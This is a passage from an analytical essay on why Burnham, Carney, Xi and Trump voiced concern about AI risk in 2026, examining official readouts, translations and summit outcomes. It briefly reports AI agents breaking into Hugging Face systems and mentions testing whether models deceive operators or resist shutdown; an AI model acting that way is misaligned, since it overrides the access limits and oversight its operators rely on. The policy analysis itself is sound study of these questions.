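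### How Sunak's institute came to brief Burnham

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Rishi Sunak deserved credit for establishing AISI. The institute had become a source of advice for Burnham, which makes it harder to choose a single explanation.

Starmer kept Sunak's institute, and in August 2025 he appointed its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as his AI adviser. She divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Cavanaugh and Singer report that by 2026 the institute was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Mythos. Its directors could therefore give Burnham an assessment based on several years of testing. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

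If Sunak acted from conviction in 2023, some of Burnham's concern in 2026 is a delayed effect of that conviction, even if Burnham doesn't share Sunak's original beliefs. A leader can create an institution that keeps collecting evidence and presenting it to later leaders, including some who take office with no interest in the subject.

It's hard to say how much AISI changed Burnham's mind. Without it, he could still have heard from Amodei and Hassabis, and the National Cyber Security Centre would still have counted attacks. But warnings from companies that sell AI can sound like hype, and a cyber security agency has less reason to study recursive self-improvement. A public institute with its own test results could make the companies' claims more credible.

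That independence has limits. AISI has no legal power to demand models, and much of the evidence in its letter came from the developers' own measurements. It also has a financial interest in the government's view of AI, because a government that fears AI has more reason to fund it. But self-interest is a less persuasive explanation for the letter because the directors emphasized their uncertainty, when they could have made a stronger case by leaving it out.

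Parliament had less access to AISI than the prime minister did. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) requested a meeting in July and wrote again to de Zoete on 7 September because its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Which politicians an institute briefs, and when, may affect who becomes concerned first.

### Carney in Shenzhen

Carney had mostly discussed AI as an economist. In 2016, as governor of the Bank of England, he warned that automation could eventually affect up to 15 million British jobs. After becoming Canada's prime minister in March 2025, he appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would emphasize economic benefits more than warnings and regulation. That June, Carney hosted the G7 summit at Kananaskis, where the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity".

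Carney's tone was different at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026. He called the absence of global governance for AI "an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop it, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). He proposed that governments start by finding ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents, as a leader whose concern came from recent accidents might well do.

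The day before, Carney had discussed AI with Xi Jinping. The official Canadian summary recorded that both leaders recognised AI's potential and its risks, and would strengthen cooperation on global governance. It named no organisation to do the work and set no timetable.

Carney's warning differed from Burnham's. He saw the "enormous risk" as the lack of governance, and he cited dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, but not loss of control. The two wanted similar international action but did not necessarily believe the same thing about AI.

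National interest could also have influenced Carney. His government was seeking closer economic ties with China to depend less on the United States, and he and Xi could agree on AI safety without either making a concession. As with Macron, though, a long-standing interest can't easily explain a warning that appeared only after the incidents of 2026.

### Was the timing a coincidence?

The timing of the three leaders' warnings looks like strong evidence for a common cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that each leader had a 10 per cent chance of speaking out that autumn for reasons of his own. If those reasons were independent, the chance that all three would speak out is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If the year's incidents raised each leader's chance to 50 per cent, the chance for all three rises to 12.5 per cent. The three warnings would then be 125 times as likely under the events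 explanation as under independent reasons.

That calculation exaggerates the evidence for events, because it starts with three leaders chosen for having spoken out. The G20 has about 20 leaders. If each had a 10 per cent chance of issuing a warning, the probability that at least three would do so is about 32 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is almost 100 per cent, so the evidence favours events by only about 3 to 1. At 50 per cent, about ten leaders should also have spoken out. Counting how many of the 20 did would be a much better test than comparing Macron, Burnham and Carney.

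The leaders may have moved together partly because the same executives were advising them, and not only because they were reacting to the same events. Anthropic signed Macron's Paris Call, and Amodei spoke to Burnham less than three weeks later. According to IBTimes UK, the principles for AI legislation that Amodei published in November included independent evaluators. Burnham's third guardrail also calls for independent experts.

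### Events do not interpret themselves

Donald Trump's government knew about the same incidents, and he concluded in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as WSOC-TV reported. Burnham reached the opposite conclusion, so something besides the incidents, such as prior beliefs, national interests or advisers, must have affected what each man learned from them.

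The attack on the pensions department shows how much interpretation an event can require. If criminals or a hostile state used AI tools to carry it out, the tools did what their users wanted, and the obvious lesson is to improve cyber defences. Burnham did order a review of every department's defences, but he also used the attack to introduce a warning about a different danger, AI that could escape human control. The Hugging Face incident is closer to loss of control, but it happened in July, and Burnham's answer in Parliament in September was still measured.

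Defenders of the events explanation can accept that leaders respond differently and still argue that incidents make concern more likely, and that a sufficiently serious one would persuade even a sceptical president. This is plausible, but it weakens their claim. If some leaders need a much bigger shock than others, the person in office still affects when a government acts, and perhaps whether it acts before the worst damage is done.

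The view that events move leaders explains Burnham's timing well. He came to office unconvinced, and his language became stronger as incidents and warnings accumulated. It explains less well why he talked about recursive self-improvement when he could have talked only about hackers. The advice he received from Narayan, AISI and the companies explains that better.

Burnham's behaviour during 2027 will be more informative than his first warning. Concern that depends on events should fade in a quiet year. If the year passes without another major incident and he still spends money and uses up diplomatic goodwill pressing a reluctant United States to accept the Manchester Compact, that would suggest the events of 2026 had given him a conviction of his own.

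## Xi and the problem of reading beliefs from official words

Burnham admitted that he had to be persuaded to put his AI minister in the Cabinet, which gave researchers some evidence of his earlier beliefs. Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, rarely says anything so unguarded in public. The party drafts his speeches, and outsiders usually see only summaries edited by state media. Specialists have still tried to work out from a few sentences whether he thinks people could lose control of AI.

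The four explanations differ on how far public words reveal private belief. Xi's colleagues, unlike Sunak's and Biden's, seldom talk to reporters about him, so researchers have to rely mainly on his official words and his government's actions.

### How a Politburo study session works

Three of Xi's main statements on AI risk come from study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the party. Under Xi the Politburo has held one roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At each session, an expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. The consultancy Trivium China found in *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have concerned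 technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Only two sessions, in 2018 and 2025, were specifically about AI.

Politburo lectures are carefully planned. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, says party officials choose the lecturer and help tailor the lecture to Xi's priorities. One professor said his 2013 lecture took more than three months to prepare, and a lecturer may go through three rehearsals. Biden's aides showed him ChatGPT and watched him react, but a Politburo lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi in that way. The date of a lecture is therefore weak evidence of when he formed a view.

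Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a readout, mainly for a Chinese audience. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that Xi uses the sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who in 2007 listed other purposes, including building consensus among the leaders and improving their public image. A readout that mentions a risk therefore shows that the leadership wants officials to attend to it, but is much weaker evidence of how likely Xi thinks the risk is.

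### What Xi said from 2018 to 2026

Official language about AI risk grew stronger over eight years:

| Date | Occasion | What outsiders could read | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Study session on AI | Summary | Ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| 30 May 2023 | Meeting on national security | Press reports | "improve the security governance of Internet data and artificial intelligence" |
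| 25 April 2025 | Study session on AI | Summary | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| 30 January 2026 | Study session on future industries | Summary, then the full speech in June | "guard against related risks" in the summary, loss of control of technology in the speech |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Full speech | "forestall loss of control" |

Some of the apparent changes come from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safe" and "secure". DigiChina translated it as "secure" in 2018, and CSET translated it as "safety" in 2025. The Chinese phrase was the same both times, but someone comparing the English texts might conclude that Xi's concern had shifted from security to safety.

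The 2018 readout was mostly about growth and technological leadership, and had one sentence near the end on preventing risks. The national security meeting in May 2023 took place on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, and the Taipei Times reported the two events together. The events were so close together that neither is likely to have caused the other. The meeting called for efforts to safeguard "political security", which in China mainly means the party's hold on power. A second passage, which the newspaper took from the Beijing Youth Daily, nearly copied the 2018 readout in asking officials to assess potential risks and ensure that AI was safe, reliable and controllable.

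The word "unprecedented" in April 2025 attracted more attention than anything Xi had said about AI risk before. The side-by-side text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* shows that the readout used two Chinese phrases, which English translators both rendered as "unprecedented". It described AI's opportunities as *qian suo wei you* (前所未有), roughly "never existed before", and its risks as *qian suo wei yu* (前所未遇), "never encountered before". The second phrase emphasises that the risks are unfamiliar, which does not necessarily mean they are very large. The readout also called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

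Readouts can leave out a lot, as one did after the Politburo's January 2026 study session on future industries such as quantum computing, nuclear fusion and robots with AI. The only instruction on risk in the summary in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* was to "guard against related risks". On 1 June the party journal Qiushi published the full speech, as CGTN (2026) had announced the day before. In it, Xi asked officials to prepare for new risks from new technologies in general, such as technology slipping out of control (*jishu shikong*, 技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. Outsiders had waited four months to read the phrase about loss of control, and they can't check whether editors changed the speech in the meantime.

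If readouts regularly drop such phrases, the absence of a subject is weak evidence that Xi didn't raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that editors keep a reference to loss of control one time in four, and that Xi was as likely as not to have mentioned it at a given session. A readout without the reference would lower the probability that he had mentioned it only from 50 to 43 per cent. He could have talked about losing control of AI in 2018 or 2025 without anyone outside knowing.

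Premier Li Qiang used such language about AI in public before Xi did in 2026. He told an international business meeting that the world risked "losing control" of frontier technology such as AI if governments regulated it too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) dates his remarks to 24 June. Li may have been following Xi's January speech, or both men may have been using a line that the leadership had already agreed. If the line was already agreed, it is evidence of the leadership's position but little evidence of Xi's own convictions.

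In July Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time, before foreign leaders and the UN secretary-general. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for AI to remain "always under human control". He placed these concerns second of four points, after openness and growth. Near the end of the official bilingual text, he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

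The Chinese version of that last sentence is more urgent. It uses a "the more, the more" construction: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures. The English translation doesn't link the response to the speed of AI in this way. The Chinese also doesn't specify who might lose control, or of what, though AI is the subject of the sentence. The People's Daily printed the whole speech, but its news summary omits this passage, going straight from China's offers of foreign aid to the closing promise of cooperation.

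### What the specialists disagree about

Specialists writing for DigiChina interpreted the April 2025 readout differently. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little it differed from earlier party messages. The readout didn't mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation soon.

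Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, took a position between the two. They wrote that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to AI safety. The leadership had never called AI risks unprecedented, and a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they noted that ethics guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan revised two months before the session had already described similar warning and response systems.

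Much of this disagreement is about what to compare. Toner looked at which technologies and dangers the readout named, and Singer looked at how strongly it described them. Both can be right, since a government can use stronger words for the same list of concerns. They differ more clearly on what to expect next. If Singer is right, new rules should follow, while Toner's reading gives no particular reason to expect them.

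The choice of lecturer caused a similar dispute. Toner thought the choice of Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist, was a sign that the Politburo wasn't especially interested in the newest models. ChinaTalk drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the two men who had lectured the Politburo on AI. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, had later co-written a paper on security risks from AGI. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology had caused disasters in the past. In the newsletter's view, they resembled Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton more than Yann LeCun, whom Macron had put on his AI commission.

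Zheng's career supports both readings. He had warned about risk, but he had also worked on robotics and industrial automation, which the party was promoting as sources of growth. If officials picked him for his robotics work, his views on risk are irrelevant. The selection would be better evidence of concern about risk if the party had passed over an equally eminent roboticist who dismissed the danger.

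Singer also thought that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety. If so, that would suggest their ideas were reaching the top of the party. ChinaTalk noted that the Chinese readout said "international" rather than "global", and that Xinhua's English report had mistranslated it. Xi was also describing the benefits of AI, while the scientists had meant that making AI safe would benefit everyone. The scientists may still have influenced the wording, but the two statements are less alike than the English translation suggests.

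Xi's wording had changed by July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, said his speech at the conference contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubted, however, that he meant alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

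Arcesati found one clue that Xi might be worried about the models themselves. Xi referred to "inherent and secondary risks", which could separate faults inside an AI system from harms that arise when people use it. The conference chair's statement, which the People's Daily printed beside the speech, supports this reading. It used the same pair of Chinese terms for AI agents, calling for stronger "inherent" safety in the agents and action on the risks "derived" from their applications. It also asked leading AI companies to put guardrails on their large models and deploy frontier models safely. The distinction therefore seems to be real in Chinese policy. Since it appeared in both documents, it probably came from officials who worked on both.

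Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributed the change to China's position in the industry. When Chinese models lagged, she wrote, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. As the models approached the frontier, China needed to show foreign governments and customers that it shared their concerns. She left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

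The timing Lu describes fits the interest explanation, but it also fits a sincere change of mind, because a leader has more reason to fear powerful models once companies in his own country can build them. The intended audience helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the language was meant only to reassure foreigners, Xi would be expected to use it with them and not in private instructions to the party. According to the Qiushi text, he mentioned loss of control to the Politburo in January, before he raised it with an international audience in July. This is moderate evidence against a purely diplomatic motive, since the January mention was one item in a list in a speech about industrial leadership.

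The January speech also came before Anthropic's Mythos alarmed banks and governments in the spring, and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If the published text is accurate, neither event could have introduced the idea to Xi, though they may have encouraged him to say it more openly.

### Coding a leader's verbs

Political scientists have a more systematic way to infer beliefs from speeches, called operational code analysis. It began with a study of another communist leadership, *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), in which Nathan Leites of RAND described the rules that seemed to guide Soviet leaders. In 1969 Alexander George turned the approach into ten questions, five about how a leader sees the political world and five about how the leader thinks people should act in it. In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a method for answering these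 questions by counting verbs.

A coder, now often a computer program, finds each verb in a speech that describes one political actor doing something to another. The coder records whether the actor is the speaker's own side or someone else, and whether the action is cooperative (supporting, promising, rewarding) or hostile (opposing, threatening, punishing). The method assumes that leaders who see the world as hostile will tend to describe others acting in hostile ways.

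The index of how friendly the leader thinks the political world is, known as P-1, uses only the statements about others:

P-1 = (cooperative statements − hostile statements) ÷ all statements about others

It runs from −1, where others are always hostile, to +1, where they always cooperate. Suppose that a leader makes these ten statements, all invented:

| Statement | Code |
|---|---|
| Our neighbour supported the treaty | Cooperative |
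| A rival blocked our chip imports | Hostile |
| The United Nations backed our proposal | Cooperative |
| The rival threatened us with sanctions | Hostile |
| An ally gave us its test results | Cooperative |
| Foreign spies robbed our laboratory | Hostile |
| Terrorists attacked our power grid | Hostile |
| A former enemy helped our engineers | Cooperative |
| The rival expelled our researchers | Hostile |
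| A foreign parliament condemned our policy | Hostile |

Four of the statements are cooperative and six are hostile, so P-1 is (4 − 6) ÷ 10, or −0.2, which means this leader sees a slightly hostile world. Suppose an editor preparing a summary cuts the three statements about spies, terrorists and the foreign parliament to avoid a diplomatic row. P-1 becomes (4 − 3) ÷ 7, or about +0.14. The leader now seems to see a slightly friendly world, although the leader's beliefs haven't changed.

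Collective drafting causes a deeper problem than editing. In his explanation of the party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026, Xi said that he had headed the drafting group, with Li Qiang and three other senior leaders as his deputies. The drafting of his speeches is less visible, but their recurring phrases suggest that many people work on them too. The verbs a committee chooses show what its members could agree to say. One member's fear of AI might be left out of the text because the others objected, or an indifferent leader might read out a warning that somebody else had wanted.

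Supporters of the method reasonably reply that a leader normally approves a speech before giving it, and that the quirks of individual drafters may average out over many texts. Researchers can also compare a leader's prepared speeches with interviews and unscripted answers. This comparison works well for an American president but poorly for Xi, who gives few of either. Kai He and Huiyun Feng nevertheless used operational code analysis in 2013 to study Xi's beliefs about foreign policy, which he has discussed far more often than AI.

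The index is also the wrong measure of beliefs about AI. It measures how a leader expects other governments and groups to behave, and the usual coding doesn't count an AI system as a political actor. A leader could think foreign governments are friendly and still be terrified of AI. A coder would also find very little to count in Xi's July speech, because most of it consists of things that "we" should do, and he complains about countries that put their own security above that of others without naming one.

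Researchers could adapt the method by counting sentences in which AI harms people, escapes their control or obeys them. Xi's speeches would still suit it poorly because they repeat the same formulas. The call to build systems for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" appears in nearly identical Chinese in the April 2025 readout, the January 2026 speech and the July 2026 speech, so counting it each time would treat one drafting decision as three pieces of evidence.

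### Whether regulation followed the words

Xi's study sessions have sometimes come before large changes. ChinaTalk cites a July 2023 session on military affairs, which preceded a purge of nine generals that December. A 2019 session on blockchain was quoted in a ministry's guidance only two years later. The delay varies so much that a year without policy changes after a session wouldn't show that Xi's words were empty.

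China had done little about the safety of frontier models by the time of the July speech. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety. The following spring ChinaTalk could find no substantive result apart from a new AI safety association, which seemed to exist mainly to talk to foreigners. China's other AI rules dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias, according to Wagner and Zhou, who also noted that the agencies writing technical standards already had detailed plans. New standards after April 2025 could therefore have appeared on schedule without Xi's intervention.

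In July 2026 Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. The July speech repeated the April 2025 call for monitoring and warning systems, which also suggests that those systems were incomplete, although party speeches often repeat demands that officials are already meeting. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies could publish.

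However, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model around the time of the conference, in what DigiChina described as a seemingly coordinated launch. A government that thought its companies' models were close to escaping control would probably not have wanted to showcase a new one. Xi could still believe that the danger was a few years away, which would be consistent with both the launch and the warning.

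### What would be better evidence

Xi's private correspondence is a possible source of evidence besides his speeches. He wrote a letter of high praise to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who takes part in international discussions on AI safety. ChinaTalk treats this as a hopeful sign. But Yao has also trained many of China's best computer scientists, so a leader who cared only about technological strength would also have had good reason to praise him. The letter would be stronger evidence if Xi had specifically praised Yao's work on safety.

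Conversations with other leaders might reveal more, since people depart from their prepared remarks when questioned. Xi discussed AI with Biden in 2023 and 2024 and with Carney in November 2026. So far the public has mainly official accounts of these talks, which raise the same problems as the Politburo readouts. Notes by a foreign participant would be useful, especially if they recorded Xi raising loss of control unprompted.

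Policy can't yet be compared across leaders, because Xi has held power for the whole period. The best available test is whether his government makes a sacrifice that only concern about AI risk would explain, and its policy on open models may offer such a test. In July Xi encouraged open source, and Schaefer sees the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Restricting those models would be a substantial sacrifice, because China would lose some of that influence.

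Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict open models, but says it is unclear whether the government is worried about alignment or about losing valuable technology to foreigners. The details of any restrictions could show which. If the government mainly wants to protect Chinese technology, it would probably keep model weights from foreign users but let domestic companies use them freely. If it fears that people could lose control of the models, it would probably also restrict their release inside China and make companies test whether a model can deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

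## Trump and the power of a leader's belief to block policy

Unlike Xi Jinping, who rarely departs from his party's drafts, Donald Trump talks about AI in social media posts, phone calls and answers to reporters. Researchers therefore have plenty of his unscripted words to study, but his message keeps changing. As a candidate he called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing in the world, and in September 2026 he called warnings about it a hoax. His presidency also tests whether a leader's belief can stop something that officials, companies or allies would otherwise do.

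An international agreement on AI needs the consent of several parties. Suppose, with invented figures, that four parties, including the American president, each have an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance of an agreement is then 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. A president who is certain to agree raises it by 10 points, to 0.7³ or 34 per cent, while one who is certain to refuse lowers it by 24 points, to zero. When most parties are inclined to agree, a leader's opposition therefore matters more than a leader's enthusiasm. But if each of the other three had only a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, an agreement would have less than a 1 per cent chance even with a willing president, so a refusal would change almost nothing. Showing that Trump's belief blocked a policy therefore requires evidence that the other parties were ready to go ahead.

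### From "the most dangerous thing" to "hoax"

In December 2023 Trump told supporters in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Two months later he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and that there was no real solution to it. His example was a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product, so he was probably thinking of deepfakes, as Biden often did. In June 2024 he agreed with the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was alarming, and said that America had to take the lead over China.

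By February 2026, Trump no longer sounded alarmed about AI. He told NBC that he hadn't used ChatGPT but knew everything about AI, according to the Lithuanian news site Lrytas. He called the technology wonderful and predicted that it would matter more than the internet and create more jobs than anything else. His opinion probably came more from what other people had told him than from using it himself.

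Trump's strongest statements followed a warning from the industry. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI companies should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day, in Ireland, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). But he accepted that AI needed some regulation, and said that winning the race with China would help deal with the risks. Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that AI would do "more good than bad".

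Trump was less guarded on social media. In the posts where he called a "STRONG AND SMART" president the only guardrail AI needed, he also accused Democrats of stirring up panic, according to an opinion article in the conservative outlet PJ Media. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

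These remarks express at least three different beliefs: that the danger is imaginary, that it is real but losing to China would be worse, and that a capable president can deal with whatever goes wrong. These beliefs lead to different policies. A president who thinks the danger is imaginary would see no need for a hotline about AI accidents. One who mainly fears losing to China might accept limits that also applied to China. One who trusts his own judgement would resist outside rules but might make a deal with another strong leader.

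### The revocation of Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris

Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI.

A belief that AI warnings are a hoax does not explain why Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. He promised to cancel it in December 2023, and two months later he was still calling AI possibly the most dangerous thing in the world. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Republicans in Congress had criticised the order too, so another Republican president would probably have cancelled it.

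Vice President JD Vance set out the new policy at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. The American refusal to sign the summit's statement blocked very little, because the text was weak and dozens of other governments supported it anyway. Vance had worked as a technology investor and may have formed his opinions independently of Trump, so the speech is weaker evidence of what Trump believed.

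Some of the government's work on AI safety survived the change of president. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. Britain had made a similar change four months earlier.

### The Beijing and White House summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). But a few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue about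 it, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. This plan predates Trump's posts about a hoax by about four months.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did much of the preparation for the second summit. On 21 September he said he and his Chinese counterpart had discussed a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and an American proposal that each country notify the other of incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had held a round of talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

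Three days later, with Xi already in Washington, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. He added that China held the same position and that "our guardrail" was the Department of Justice. Members of Congress and AI executives had been urging him to seek a safety framework at the summit.

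The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. It didn't define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A definition would matter because a government might, for instance, report a cyberattack by runaway AI agents but not a model that deceived its testers in a laboratory.

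Officials seem to have kept some room to act despite Trump's dismissal of the danger, since Bessent was negotiating about AI incidents within days of Trump's posts. But this doesn't necessarily mean they worked around him. Trump had discussed the subject with Xi in May, and the channel placed no restriction on American companies. He could have thought most warnings were nonsense and still wanted the Chinese to tell him when one of their systems went wrong.

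Bessent later said he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Cabinet members usually credit the president whether he ordered something or merely allowed it, so the phrase is weak evidence of which he did here. A record of Trump rejecting a stronger proposal and accepting this one would show how much freedom his officials had.

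### Whether China shared Trump's position

Xi's words at the White House don't match Trump's description of them. Xi named AI first among the subjects the two countries should discuss, and said they had a responsibility to ensure its development was "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI might threaten humanity.

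Trump's claim is easier to defend if he only meant that China didn't want limits on development either. Xi didn't publicly propose a cap on model size or a pause in training, and he could call for human control without slowing any Chinese company. China was also objecting to American export controls on chips, the most effective limit anyone has placed on its AI industry. Xi might well have refused a binding agreement if Trump had offered one. Nobody outside the talks can tell, because Trump publicly ruled out such an offer before the two men met.

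### "Super intelligence", the accord and the coordinator

Trump's clearest contribution to the dialogue was its name. He had begun calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, and used the term at the United Nations in September. On the Monday before the summit, Bessent still called the new arrangement an AI dialogue. By Saturday the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Chinese state media still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks in November.

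Trump uses "superintelligence" as a compliment for today's technology. The term usually means a future system, which is what the people he dismissed fear most.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Trump had just said that AI needed no guardrail except himself, so both steps are odd, although neither reduced his authority.

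Officials then set a timetable for the accord. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they would "aim to" have independent board committees review compliance. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. The government was asking companies to guard against something close to loss of control while the president was telling the public that robots wouldn't take over.

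### "Bad elements" in Shenzhen

Trump softened his language at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told the other leaders that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

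An early report, IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), dropped the word "globalist" when it paraphrased Trump as opposing stringent regulation, which would suggest that he objected to how strict the rules might be. His actual words also concern who would write them. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the same distinction in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration was willing to sign other kinds of international agreements. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain and India, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

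*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi repeated in Shenzhen that AI had to stay under human control and asked for more coordination against its risks. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, noted that the Chinese readout contained a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no breakthrough.

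It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He sat beside Trump at the talks with Xi, but press accounts of the trip mention no separate session of the dialogue.

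After the trip, two announcements went further than anything Trump had accepted in September. On 20 November Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they would still have to decide which operations count as major.

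Trump told reporters the same day that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore create "joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

This is more consistent with his earlier statements than it first appears. In September he described the guardrail as a strong president, or his Department of Justice. In November he extended that role to two strong presidents, telling Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump may have no settled view of how dangerous AI is but firmly believe that leaders should handle it personally. That would explain why he could accept guardrails agreed with Xi a day after rejecting global rules.

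Events and votes could also have changed his position. A growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House cyber director. His party had lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In Shenzhen, 16 days after that defeat, he still rejected regulation. This is some evidence of conviction, though it would be stronger if he had to face the voters again himself.

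### Competition, chips and advisers

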